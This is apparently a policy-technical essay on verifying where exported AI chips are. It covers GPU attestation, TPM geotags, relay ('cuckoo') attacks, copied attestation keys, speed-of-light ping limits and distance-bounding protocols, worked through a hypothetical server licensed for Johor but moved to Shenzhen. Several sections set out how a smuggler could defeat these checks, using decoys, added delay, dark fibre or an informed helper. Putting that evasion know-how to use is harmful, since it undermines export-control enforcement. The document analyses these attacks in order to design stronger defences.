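The measurements cover the GPU's vBIOS and driver, so they don't show what job the GPU is running or for whom. The driver is the same whether the GPU is idle, forecasting the weather or training a language model. Attestation of a protected environment on the server's main processor can cover more of the software, but linking that report to the GPU's is a separate problem.

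### Measured locations and written-in locations

Nvidia could add a location claim to the report, since the format can carry one, but whether that would help depends on how the location got into the device. A measured location comes from a signal that changes when the device moves, such as the radio signals from navigation satellites. A written-in location is a label that an administrator stored in the device. One can tell them apart by asking whether the reported location would change if somebody moved the device and touched nothing else.

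The IETF standard's location claim requires only a latitude and longitude. A device can also report the accuracy of its position, and either the time it obtained the position or the position's age in seconds, but these fields are optional. The format would also accept fixed coordinates typed in by an administrator.

Cloud software moves customers' work between servers automatically, sometimes into a country with different data laws. *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2015) describes a working system that used written-in locations and was meant to keep work on servers in approved places. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the design, and staff from Intel and other technology companies took part in the project.

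The design uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that stores keys and measurements separately from the server's main processor. When setting up a server, an administrator writes a "geotag", a label for the server's location, into the TPM's permanent memory. Each time the server launches its hypervisor, the software that runs several customers' systems on one machine, the TPM adds the geotag to its measurements of the start-up software. The server then sends signed digests of the software and the geotag to a "trust authority", which acts as the verifier. If the authority approves, the cloud software may place work on that server or move work to it.

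Bartock and colleagues also describe a dashboard that shows managers whether each server passes. It compares the server's current location value with a "golden" one, and they suggest measuring as often as every five minutes. The golden value is the geotag from the day of set-up, and the current value is the same geotag read back from the TPM. If the holder ships the server to Shenzhen, the TPM goes with it and the two values still match. The server would keep passing even if it were checked every five minutes for a year, because the check doesn't measure where the server is.

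The design therefore binds the label to the TPM, so the comparison fails if somebody replaces the label. It still passes if somebody moves the server to another building, because nothing ties the TPM to its location. Bartock and colleagues write that management tools can use the stored information to "confirm the location of the host", but that is true only if the administrator wrote the right label and nobody has moved the server since.

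This is still useful to a cooperative cloud company that guards its buildings and keeps its labels up to date. It stops a program from faking the label, and the company can automatically enforce a rule about countries across thousands of servers. It won't detect a move if the technician forgets to update the records, because the geotag is one of those records. It is even weaker against a holder who lies. In Johor, the administrator works for the holder, who could write "Johor" into a server that had never been there. Having Nvidia or an inspector write and lock the label would prevent that, but would not prevent a later move.

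*The Proximate Location Claim* (Mandyam, 2024) proposed a different kind of measurement, in which one device reports another's location relative to its own. A trusted device fixed to the floor of the Johor data centre could attest to the location of the servers around it. The proposal was an individual draft that has since expired, and the final IETF standard contains no such claim. Someone would also have to guard the fixed device and make sure it was detecting the server itself and not another machine answering on the server's behalf.

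### The cuckoo problem

A valid report with no location claim doesn't prove where the device is. An inspector who connects a laptop to a server in Johor and gets a perfect report back can't conclude from it that the GPU is inside that server. Parno explained why in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008).

Parno, then at Carnegie Mellon University, considered a user, Alice, who wants to know whether her computer has been infected. She asks the computer's TPM for a signed report on its software. Malware on the computer intercepts her request and sends it to an attacker, who has another computer with a genuine TPM and clean software. That TPM signs a report containing Alice's nonce, the malware passes the report back, and every check succeeds. Parno called this a cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own.

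Nobody forged anything in this exchange, but the manufacturer's certificate guarantees only that the public key belongs to "some TPM, not a specific TPM", as Parno put it. Alice had no reliable way to learn which key belonged to the TPM in her own computer.

Parno used formal logic to find the faulty assumption. Three of the rules in the model are enough to show the problem:

- A TPM on a physically secure computer is trustworthy: On(t, c) ∧ PhysSecure(c) → Trusted(t).
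- A TPM on a computer that is not physically secure is not trustworthy: On(t, c) ∧ ¬PhysSecure(c) → ¬Trusted(t).
- If a computer reports that a TPM is on it, the TPM is on it: CompSaysOn(c, t) → On(t, c).

Alice's computer is physically secure but falsely reports that it contains the attacker's TPM. The rules then imply that the attacker's TPM is on her computer and is trustworthy. But the TPM is on the attacker's machine, which is not secure, so the rules also imply that the TPM is untrustworthy. The contradiction comes from accepting the computer's own report about which TPM it contains. Alice needs to get that fact from a source other than the machine she is testing.

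The inspector in Johor has the same problem. The earlier advice was to test servers electronically because a dummy with a good label can't pass, but this holds only if the dummy can't communicate with a real GPU. A dummy with a network connection could forward the inspector's nonce to the real GPU in Shenzhen and return the GPU's answer. This is called a relay. The report would contain the right individual number, because the right GPU would have signed it.

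An inspector could unplug the server from the network before testing it, but Parno rejected this as a complete solution. A hidden wireless connection might remain, and an attacker who had extracted the remote TPM's key could give it to the local machine, which would then need no connection. Unplugging is probably still worth doing for AI accelerators, because Petrie's account of how hard Nvidia's key is to extract suggests that most smugglers could set up a relay far more easily than they could copy the key. The inspector would need a self-contained verifier that doesn't use the data centre's network, and would have to check for other connections.

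Parno's other remedies give Alice an independent way to identify the TPM. Parno considered the strongest to be a special socket wired directly to the TPM, which would stop software on the computer from intercepting her request. It would need co-operation across the industry, and Parno thought it unlikely to happen. More cheaply, the manufacturer could print a fingerprint of the TPM's public key on the computer's case, for Alice to compare with the key in the report. This has the same problem as tags, because an attacker could, as Parno noted, cover or replace a barcode on a public computer. A third party could also certify that the TPM belongs to a particular machine, but it would first have to find out which TPM the machine contained.

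An official working from an office has a harder task than Alice, who can see her computer. A list of the eight GPUs' keys, recorded at the time of sale, would prevent the holder from substituting another genuine GPU, but the holder could still relay the official's messages to the right GPU in the wrong country. If the official sends a nonce to an internet address in Johor and gets a correctly signed reply from that address, the nonce could have been relayed to Shenzhen and signed there. Parno considered distance bounding, which times the signed reply to set an upper bound on how far away the key is, but the TPMs of 2008 were much too slow for it.

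### What a copied key can do

Remote attestation assumes that each secret key stays in the chip it was made for. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks, including TEE.fail, that obtained attestation keys from server processors. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the part of a processor that protects running code and data from the machine's owner and can attest to them.

A computer that holds a copy of a chip's key can answer as the chip from anywhere. It can also sign the digests of approved software whatever software is running, so attestation no longer proves the machine's identity or its condition. The copy undermines a location check most when it is kept where the chip is supposed to be. If a smuggler could copy a GPU's key into a cheap computer in the Johor data centre, that computer could answer as the GPU, quickly and from the licensed address, while the GPU worked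 in Shenzhen.

Revocation helps only once the manufacturer knows which key to revoke, and a report signed with a copied key contains nothing to show that the key was copied. A verifier might notice if the original device and the one using the copied key both responded and their reports conflicted. A smuggler could avoid this by keeping the original device out of contact with the verifier.

The number of keys a smuggler needs depends on how strict the verifier is. If the verifier accepts any key that Nvidia has certified, one copied key could stand in for every server in a shipment. If it checks each report against the list of GPUs sold, the smuggler needs the key from every diverted GPU, which means eight extractions for the Johor server alone. Extracting a key may also damage a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars. Checking reports against a list of individual keys is therefore one of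 the cheapest defences available, even though it doesn't make any single key harder to copy.

The 2025 results are about server processors' keys, so they do not directly show that anyone can copy the key in an Nvidia GPU. They could still make a GPU's report less trustworthy. Blackwell GPUs depend on a TEE in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI companies against the most capable states. A holder with a copied processor key could vouch for protection that was not there, even if the GPU's own key was safe.

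Intel and AMD reply that, as mentioned earlier, their protections do not cover physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues describe this exclusion as normal for commercial AI accelerators. The exclusion is reasonable for ordinary cloud computing, where the main threats are malicious software and other customers. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may trust a device on its own premises but not the same device in someone else's hands.

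Export control applies to devices that are in someone else's hands. The company that might want to deceive the official owns the building, employs the guards and can keep the server on a workbench for as long as it likes. The manufacturers' exclusion of physical attacks therefore leaves out the opponent the official should worry about most, although attestation remains strong evidence when the holder can only forge papers and redirect messages. Thiergart and colleagues want future accelerators to resist physical tampering, but they warn that such features take years to develop, which is too late for the chips already in Johor.

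## Measuring location from the time a reply takes

Remote attestation can show the official which server replied, but not where it is. The official could get the server's position from navigation satellites, from its internet address, or from how long its replies take to arrive. Most proposals for AI chips rely on reply times. So does Nvidia's location tool, which measures delays in communication with the company's servers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*.

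In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Brass and Aarne compared ways to locate a device. They reported that, in good conditions, satellite positioning is accurate to about 3 metres, and mapping from nearby transmitters such as mobile-phone masts to between 50 and 500 metres. Reply timing is accurate only to between 10 and 1,000 km. Brass and Aarne still preferred reply timing for AI chips because the more precise methods are much easier to fake.

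### Satellite signals and network addresses

A satellite receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals often can't get through a data centre's walls, and attackers can fake GPS because its civilian signals aren't encrypted. IAPS cites a working attack that cost about $200 and an experiment in which University of Texas researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything wrong.

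An attacker could not forge signed satellite signals. An implementation proposal with no named author, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests using the signed signals of Galileo, the European system, at data centres near sensitive borders, where the owners would have to install antennas. But a receiver finds the position of its antenna, and nothing in the signature proves that the antenna is near the server. A holder could put the antenna on a roof in Johor and forward everything it picks up, signatures included, to a receiver in Shenzhen.

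A network address is easier to obtain than a measurement of reply time. Every message on the internet carries the address of the machine it came from, and public registries record which organisation holds each block of addresses. Lookup services use those records to guess where a machine is. The guess can be wrong even without any deception, and a holder can easily send the server's traffic through a machine in another country, so that outsiders see only that machine's address.

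In 2026, the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which US rules bar from export to China, in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reported that Lava could not say where the chips physically were. Lava found them through DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia program that data-centre operators install to monitor their servers. The program is meant for internal use, but outsiders can often reach it, sometimes without a password. Nvidia did not deny the finding, but told Tom's Hardware that smuggling was insignificant.

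Lava had monitoring data describing a B300 and an address in China Telecom's network. The address is good evidence of who ran the network. But a national telecom company serves many cities and can operate abroad, so the address does not identify a building, or even a country with certainty. The monitoring data is weaker evidence of identity than an attestation, because the chip did not sign it. Measuring the machines' reply times from several Chinese cities might have helped narrow down their location.

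### A limit set by the speed of light

Reply timing works because no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the device a message and measures the round-trip time, which is how long the reply takes to arrive by the landmark's own clock. In the US debate, people often call the method "ping-based", after the ping, a short message that asks a computer to reply.

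Let d be the straight-line distance between landmark and device, c the speed of light, t the round-trip time and p the time the device spends preparing its answer. The message has to cover at least the distance d, which takes at least d/c. The device then spends p, and the reply needs at least another d/c. Therefore

t ≥ 2d/c + p, which rearranges to d ≤ c(t − p)/2.

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond (ms). If a reply takes 2 ms and the verifier subtracts nothing for processing time, the device is at most 300 × 2 / 2 = 300 km away. Each extra millisecond that the verifier cannot explain adds 150 km to this limit. The delay might come from a winding cable, a queue in a busy router or a slow processor. Such delays make the limit looser but still correct, because they can only lengthen the reply time.

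Subtracting p is risky because the holder may be able to make the chip answer faster than normal. Suppose the official subtracts 1.5 ms, the chip's normal answering time, but the holder gets it to answer in 0.5 ms. The signal then has an extra millisecond for the round trip, so the server could be 150 km beyond the official's limit. The official should therefore subtract only the shortest time in which any version of the device could answer, or zero if nobody knows that time.

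A strict distance limit has to use the speed of light in a vacuum, because no equipment can send a signal faster. Light in ordinary optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, or 200 km per millisecond, so a 2 ms round trip through fibre means the device is at most 200 km away. This smaller limit assumes that the signal travels through fibre, as most long-distance internet traffic does. Radio and laser links carry signals through air or space at almost the vacuum speed, and a holder who used one for most of the route could be nearly 300 km away and still reply in 2 ms.

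Brass and Aarne judged, from a moderate amount of experimenting with real ping times, that a strict limit based on the vacuum speed would often fail to confirm chips that really were nearby, perhaps more than half the time. In their example, the choice of speed affects whether China can be ruled out. The chip is in Tokyo, the nearest landmark is in Osaka, and the measured average one-way time between the two cities is 4.665 ms. At the fibre speed, the chip is within 933 km of Osaka, and they conclude that it is implausible for the chip to be in China. At the vacuum speed, the limit is about 1,400 km, which does not exclude Shanghai, roughly 1,360 km from Osaka.

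The fibre speed is probably good enough against a holder who only forges papers and reroutes messages. Brass and Aarne doubt that faster links would be practical for most smugglers, partly because switching between fibre and radio or laser at each end adds delay. If the holder has a state's resources, the official should use the vacuum speed and put a landmark closer to the chip. A landmark in Tokyo would settle the question at either speed.

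### The Johor server and a landmark in Singapore

The Johor case is easier, because China is much further away. Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the licensed data centre is 50 km from it. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from the landmark, and the nearest Chinese city of any size, Sanya on the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km from it. The shortest possible reply time from each place is the round-trip distance divided by the signal's speed.

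| Place | Distance from the landmark | Shortest reply at vacuum speed | Shortest reply through fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed site in Johor | 50 km | 0.3 ms | 0.5 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 2 ms | 3 ms |
| Sanya | 2,000 km | 13.3 ms | 20 ms |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 17.3 ms | 26 ms |

Any reply in under 17.3 ms rules out Shenzhen, and any reply in under 13.3 ms also rules out Sanya. A threshold of 10 ms would be sensible, because it places the server within 1,500 km of Singapore, with a margin of 500 km before Sanya and 1,100 km before Shenzhen. A server that really is in Johor needs only 0.5 ms for a direct trip through fibre, which leaves 9.5 ms for indirect cables, busy routers and its own processing.

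That allowance has to include the time the chip takes to sign its answer. If signing took 12 ms, an honest server would fail the 10 ms test every time. The official could raise the threshold to 17 ms, which would still exclude Shenzhen but would no longer exclude Hainan.

Passing the test shows that the server is not in Shenzhen, but not that it is where the licence requires it to be. The area within 1,500 km of Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and Bangkok, and a server moved to any of them could pass. Even a perfect 0.5 ms reply would not show whether the server was in Johor or Singapore. Brass and Aarne therefore separate the problem of showing that a chip is outside forbidden territory, which they think is feasible now, from the much harder problem of finding out where an arbitrary chip is.

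### What further landmarks add

A second landmark gives a second circle, and the device must be inside both. Suppose the Singapore landmark gets a reply in 2 ms, which gives a radius of 300 km, and a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets one in 3 ms, which gives a radius of 450 km. On the line through the two cities, the Singapore circle extends from Kuala Lumpur to a point 300 km beyond Singapore. The Kuala Lumpur circle ends 150 km beyond Singapore, so it shortens the stretch where the device could be from 600 km to 450 km.

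If the reply to Kuala Lumpur had taken 4 ms, its circle would have had a radius of 600 km and ruled out none of that stretch. One landmark in the next town may narrow the region more than a hundred distant ones. Extra landmarks help when they are near the device and on different sides of it, so that their circles overlap in a small area.

Repeating the measurement also helps. Congestion can slow a reply, but nothing can make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so the fastest of many replies gives the tightest valid limit. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests taking about 20 measurements from each landmark and keeping the minimum. An average would still give a valid limit, but a looser one. In the Tokyo example, a fastest round trip only 0.3 ms below the average would have excluded Shanghai under the strict rule.

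Many published methods go further and estimate the actual distance from the delay. Each landmark first pings other landmarks at known positions to measure how delay usually relates to distance in its region. *GeoFINDR* (2025), a paper on checking the location of cloud machines, describes an early tool, CBDG, that fitted a straight line to such measurements. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes other methods that use past measurements to estimate the most likely location.

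The internet makes it difficult to estimate distance from reply time. IAPS reports that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. It also traced a message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich and Stockholm again, covering about 11,050 km when the straight-line distance is 7,500 km. The two directions of a trip can also differ in speed, so half the round-trip time may be a poor estimate of either. The CPV method (client presence verification; Abdou and colleagues, 2015) allows for this difference. The physical limit doesn't need this correction, because it depends only on the total round-trip time.

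Calibration narrows the region where the device could be, but makes it less certain that the device is inside it. The unsigned proposal recommends setting the maximum distance for each delay with a curve that lies above about 95% of the landmarks' own measurements. In the other 5% or so, the real distance was greater than this maximum. A region calculated this way is acceptable for deciding which servers to inspect first, but it is weak evidence for accusing a company of smuggling.

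### Why a slow reply proves nothing

A fast reply proves that whatever answered is near the landmark. When a reply is slow, the official can't tell from the delay alone whether the device is distant, is nearby on a congested network, or is nearby and waited before answering. If the Johor server replies in 30 ms, it may be in Shenzhen, or it may be in Johor and the data centre has a poor connection that day.

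A dishonest holder can exploit this by adding delay, which enlarges every circle until the region covers both where the server is and where it should be. Some researchers, including Gondree and Peterson (2013), test only whether the measurements are consistent with the claimed location, and IAPS reports that they therefore consider such attacks irrelevant to their method. That test doesn't work for export control, because a 30 ms reply from a server in Shenzhen would also be consistent with a location in Johor. The official has to check whether the measurements exclude every forbidden place, and a slow reply cannot exclude them all.

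Adding delay does more damage to methods that estimate distance. Suppose a server in Shenzhen has to appear to be in Johor. A landmark in Tokyo is about 2,900 km from Shenzhen and 5,300 km from Johor, so the holder can delay each reply to Tokyo until its timing matches that of a server in Johor. If every landmark were closer to Shenzhen than to Johor, the estimates would agree on the wrong location. Gill and colleagues tested such attacks in a 2010 study. According to IAPS's summary, the attacks could shift the apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection, and smaller shifts were more likely to go undetected.

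The same attack fails against a landmark in Singapore, because the holder would have to make replies from Shenzhen arrive in less than 17.3 ms, and adding delay only makes them arrive later. A strict limit from a landmark close to the claimed site is therefore much harder to defeat than an estimate based on distant landmarks, even if the estimate uses far more measurements.

Holders can, however, speed up their replies somewhat. They can lease "dark fibre", an unused strand in an existing cable, and send messages along it without the detours and queues of the public internet. IAPS roughly prices it at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. For a line between Kaliningrad, in Russia, and Gdansk, about 100 km away in Poland, that is $7,800 to $117,000 a month, and a large company or a state may already have such a line. Dark fibre can make a device appear closer than it is on a calibrated curve,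 which assumes the usual detours, but messages still cannot travel faster than light does in fibre. Radio and laser links can exceed that speed, but not the speed of light in a vacuum.

Delay can still be useful as a warning. AI Frontiers points out that heavy tampering would produce a suspiciously wide region of possible locations, possibly the whole globe. A server that has replied in 3 ms for a year and suddenly takes 30 ms is also worth investigating, although a change of internet provider could explain it. The unsigned proposal would flag a chip only after a consistent pattern over hours or days. The sensible response to a slow reply is to measure again and, if it stays slow, ask for other evidence.

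### Placing and protecting the landmarks

Because only fast replies count, the verifier needs landmarks close enough to honest devices for them to reply in time. How close depends on the distance R from the landmark to the nearest forbidden territory, since an honest device has to answer in less than 2R/c. For Singapore and Hainan this limit is 13.3 ms, which is generous. For a landmark in Gdansk, about 100 km from Russian territory, it is less than 0.7 ms. One slow router might make a device in the same city fail that test, and a holder in Kaliningrad with a leased fibre could answer in about 1 ms, faster than many honest devices in Gdansk.

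The number of landmarks needed also depends on the question. Brass and Aarne thought that several dozen at most would be enough to check that chips were outside the restricted countries. A few could cover each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, because those regions are far from China and Russia. Parts of East Asia, South-East Asia and Eastern Europe might need one for each major city. For good accuracy worldwide, AI Frontiers estimates fewer than 500, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 near major data centres.

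A landmark's connection is as important as its distance. The unsigned proposal recommends landmarks with direct links to the internet providers that chip owners use. A rented cloud server may send its traffic over the cloud company's private network first, which can add several hundred kilometres to the limit even when no one is cheating. Owners also have to cooperate, because an ordinary firewall blocks unexpected messages from outside. Avellar and Grunewald note that a chip in a crate or warehouse cannot answer, so timing can begin only after someone installs and connects it.

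Landmarks also have to be where their records place them. In one run of the study *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, one of 169 landmarks reported a round trip of under a millisecond, although its registered position was far from the machine. That position was presumably wrong, and the researchers dropped the landmark because it disagreed with all the others.

An attacker who controls a landmark can do the same thing on purpose by reporting that a reply took 2 ms when it took 30 ms. IAPS cites work by Jiang and colleagues (2021) in which controlling a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. Landmarks inside China would give finer measurements there, but the Chinese state could more easily tamper with them. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a protocol in which landmarks sign their measurements and the calculations are designed to tolerate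 a large fraction of dishonest participants. The strict limit allows a simpler defence. If the official expects at most one dishonest landmark, they can require two landmarks under separate control to report fast enough replies before believing either.

Some designs have the device do the timing, by sending messages to the landmarks and measuring how long the answers take. This can protect the owner's privacy. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a device that works out its own position and reveals only that it is in a permitted area. But timing by the device creates two problems that do not arise when the landmark does the timing. First, the device must make sure that the landmarks are real. Scott Best of Rambus, a chip-design company, told Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that the owner of a private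 data centre can imitate any Google server, and so convince a chip that it is 5 ms from one. He proposes that the landmarks authenticate their messages. Second, the device needs a clock that the holder cannot slow down, since a slow clock would make every delay look shorter.

To tell Johor from Singapore, or one building from another, the verifier could put a landmark inside the licensed data centre. A reply in 0.01 ms would place the server within 1.5 km of the landmark, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says that, in general, a landmark very close to the device can be very precise. But this landmark would be in the holder's building, so the holder could ship it to Shenzhen with the server and the replies would stay just as fast. The verifier would need other landmarks to keep checking the landmark's position, or a seal that fixed it to the building.

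A system from Caspia Technologies has a similar weakness. Mark Tehranipoor, the company's co-founder, told Semiconductor Engineering that machines ping their neighbours and detect if one leaves. Like Nvidia's claim about NVSwitch links, this shows only that the machines are together. It would still be useful against a smuggler trying to take one server out of a large cluster.

### How accurate the measurements have been

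Published accuracy figures look encouraging, but most come from experiments in which nobody tried to cheat. The unsigned proposal reports that Kohls and Diaz (2022) located machines in Europe with a median error of under 100 km, using 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 machines, and that the *BFT-PoLoc* team achieved similar precision in the United States with 450. IAPS cites a median error of under 10 km from Ma and colleagues (2023), who had excellent landmark coverage.

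Half of a method's estimates are off by more than its median error, and the median doesn't show how much more. A method with a median error of 80 km that is occasionally wrong by 800 km will produce many false alarms when an official applies it to thousands of servers near a border. An upper limit on distance is therefore more useful for enforcement than a typical error.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates*, published in June 2026, shows how much the result depends on having a landmark nearby. Its researchers rented GPUs from commercial providers and tested whether timing agreed with the advertised locations. For a machine advertised as being in Sofia, Bulgaria, they tried 48 landmarks and got measurements from 30. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out 9 of 11 false locations, including New York, but not Reykjavik. The researchers needed the machine's network address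 to choose between Reykjavik and Sofia.

They did better with RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices that volunteers host around the world. With 167 of these as landmarks, they placed a V100, an older Nvidia chip, within 270 km of its declared site and rejected all 11 false locations. The smallest circle had a radius of 298 km. They placed a newer B200, which had a landmark closer by, within 44 km of its declared site.

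These results apply to smuggling with two caveats. The researchers calculated their circles, which they call speed-of-light limits, using the speed of light in fibre. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the V100's smallest circle would have a radius of about 450 km. The false locations were also easy to rule out. The list for the Sofia machine included Sydney, Tokyo and Buenos Aires but no city in a neighbouring country, and a smuggler is more likely to be a few hundred kilometres from the permitted site than on another continent. These caveats would matter little for Johor, because even a circle with a 450 km radius around Singapore would be far from China.

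Engineers have also tried the method on Nvidia's H100, one of the chips that the export controls cover. Transformer describes a successful demonstration whose landmarks were servers rented from Google Cloud Run, an on-demand computing service. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary". Neither account names who built the prototype or gives a measured error, so the demonstration is evidence that an H100 can take part in such an exchange, but not of how precisely the method can locate it. Using rented servers does suggest that a first set of landmarks would not need new buildings or special hardware.

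An ordinary ping also times the wrong component, because the reply normally comes from the server's operating system or network equipment rather than the GPU. Most AI accelerators cannot run the timed exchange themselves, so in the anonymous proposal the server's main processor runs it and passes on messages that the accelerator has signed. A reply in 3 ms would then prove only that some machine is within 450 km of Singapore, and the official would still have to rule out a relay to the licensed GPUs in Shenzhen.

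## Making sure the timed reply comes from the device itself

Suppose the server licensed for Johor is actually in Shenzhen, and its owner has left a cheap computer running at the licensed address. The computer answers a ping from the Singapore landmark in 1 ms and relays the official's nonce to Shenzhen for the eight GPUs to sign. The official has a reply from somewhere within 150 km of Singapore and eight valid signatures from the right GPUs, but the GPUs are 2,600 km away.

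The cheap computer is a decoy that needs no secret key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates timing as harder to fake than GPS because an adversary would need to relay signals at the speed of light. That is true only if nothing but the chip can give the timed answer. Here the decoy answers the ping itself, and the nonce can be relayed slowly because nobody is timing it. Rezabek and colleagues point out that standard attestation gives a remote verifier no way to detect a relay, so the official can't find it in the signed reports either.

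The same fault occurs in cloud computing even when no reply is timed. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes an attack in which someone obtains a genuine attestation report from a processor on their own workbench and copies the certificates that a reputable organisation publishes for its machines. The verifier accepts the report and certificates together because it can't tell that they come from different machines.

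### Timing the signature

The official could time the signed reply instead of the ping. The landmark would start its clock when it sent the nonce and stop it when the GPU's signature arrived. The decoy can't sign, so the nonce would have to travel to Shenzhen and back, which takes at least 17.3 ms.

This works if the GPU signs quickly. If signing always takes less than 5 ms, an honest server in Johor can pass the 10 ms test without the official subtracting anything. But suppose a signature takes about 100 ms and the official doesn't know exactly how long. If the official subtracts nothing, the signing time adds 100 ms × 150 km/ms = 15,000 km to the distance limit. A circle with that radius covers about 85% of the Earth's surface, including China.

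Subtracting the usual 100 ms signing time would be worse. If the holder got the GPU to sign in 80 ms, a fibre relay to Shenzhen would return the signature after 80 + 26 = 106 ms. The official would be left with 6 ms and would pass a server in China.

De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik (2020), in *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem*, judged that signing times in trusted processors varied too much for this kind of check. They wanted to know whether a trusted component was inside a particular device, such as a phone on the table, so they could tolerate errors of only a few nanoseconds, each of which changes the distance limit by 15 cm. The official only has to tell Johor from Shenzhen and can tolerate errors of several milliseconds, roughly a million times as large. Their objection therefore matters for export control only if signing is slow, or if a holder can speed it up by several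 milliseconds.

### Single bits first, the signature afterwards

Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, found a way to use a signature without timing it. They presented the idea at a conference in 1993. Distance bounding is a protocol in which a timed exchange and a secret key together limit how far away the key holder can be. With the GPU as prover and the landmark as verifier, it has three steps:

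1. The GPU chooses n random bits, m₁ to mₙ, and sends the landmark a commitment to them. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: it hides the bits, but the GPU cannot change them afterwards.
2. The landmark sends a random bit, a₁, and starts its clock. The GPU immediately replies with r₁ = a₁ ⊕ m₁, which means that it returns the same bit if m₁ is 0 and the opposite bit if m₁ is 1. They repeat this for all n bits, and the landmark times every round.
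3. The GPU opens the commitment and signs the full list of challenges it received and replies it sent. The landmark checks the signature, the commitment and each reply, and works out the distance limit from the slowest round.

The signature can take 100 ms or a minute without affecting the measurement, because only the second step is timed. The calculation in that step is about the simplest a chip can do, so a holder could save almost no time by speeding it up.

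The decoy in Johor has to reply to a₁ before it could hear back from Shenzhen. If it doesn't know m₁, it has to guess the reply, and will be right half the time. It can learn m₁ from the GPU's reply if it sends the GPU a guessed challenge before the landmark sends the real one. It can then answer the landmark correctly whatever the real challenge is. But the GPU will later sign a list containing the guessed challenge, and the landmark will reject the list if the guess was wrong, which also happens half the time.

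Either way, the decoy passes a round with probability 1/2. The bits are random and independent, so it passes all n rounds with probability (1/2)ⁿ. For n = 20, that is 1 in 1,048,576. A smuggler who tried once a day would wait almost 2,900 years on average for a success, and each failed check would appear in the official's records.

The commitment guards against a different attack, in which a distant prover sends each reply before receiving the challenge to seem closer than it is. Without a commitment, the prover could see the challenges and then claim whatever values of m made its replies correct. Because the commitment fixes those values in advance, the prover has to guess each challenge, and its chance of success is again (1/2)ⁿ.

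Some later designs drop the signature. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) describes one by Hancke and Kuhn in which the verifier and prover share a secret key, so the verifier can calculate the right answers itself. They use the key to produce two lists of bits, and each challenge selects which list the prover must read its next answer from. A decoy that asks the prover early learns the right answer half the time and can guess otherwise, so it passes a round with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Twenty rounds would let through about 1 attempt in 315, and matching the security of 20 rounds of Brands and Chaum's protocol takes 49 rounds. Sharing the key is also awkward for export control, because anyone who broke into the verifier's records could imitate the chips.

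### Frauds that it stops and frauds that it doesn't

Cryptographers have colourful names for the ways of cheating such a protocol. The table applies them to Johor.

| Fraud | How it would work | Does Brands and Chaum's protocol stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Relay ("mafia fraud") | A decoy in Johor forwards challenges to the GPU in Shenzhen | Yes, except with probability (1/2)ⁿ |
| Early reply ("distance fraud") | The GPU in Shenzhen answers before the challenges reach it | Yes, except with probability (1/2)ⁿ |
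| Informed helper ("terrorist fraud") | The holder gives the decoy the secret bits, and the GPU signs afterwards | No |
| Copied key | The decoy has a copy of the GPU's signing key | No |

The informed helper is the main fraud to guard against in a check for AI chips. The random bits m₁ to mₙ are useful only while they are secret, and a holder who could read them from the server could send them to a decoy in Johor before the landmark's first challenge. The decoy would answer every round correctly and in time, then send the list of challenges and replies to the GPU in Shenzhen, which would sign it without the signing key ever leaving the GPU.

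To prevent this, the GPU itself must choose the bits, keep them hidden from the holder, and give the timed replies. It must also answer only once per commitment. Otherwise the decoy could use a false challenge to learn the bits, then have the GPU repeat the exchange with the real challenges and sign a correct list.

In the unsigned proposal for AI chips, the server's main processor does the timed work. If the main processor chooses the bits and the GPU only signs the result, the holder may be able to access the bits. If the main processor also signs, the distance limit applies to the main processor, so the holder could leave it in Johor and ship the GPUs elsewhere.

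### From radio to the internet

Engineers developed distance bounding mainly for short distances. Thieves can relay the signal of a wireless car key from inside a house to the car outside, and similar relays work against contactless payment cards and door passes. A limit of a few metres stops these relays, but enforcing it requires timing to within a few nanoseconds. According to De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, such timing requires ultra-wideband radios and precise clocks wired securely to the trusted component, which ordinary devices in 2020 did not have.

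These conditions explain why the challenges are single bits. At a million bits per second, a slow rate for a simple radio link, receiving a 64-bit challenge takes 64 microseconds, long enough for light to travel almost 10 km and back. Sending one bit and answering it at once avoids this delay.

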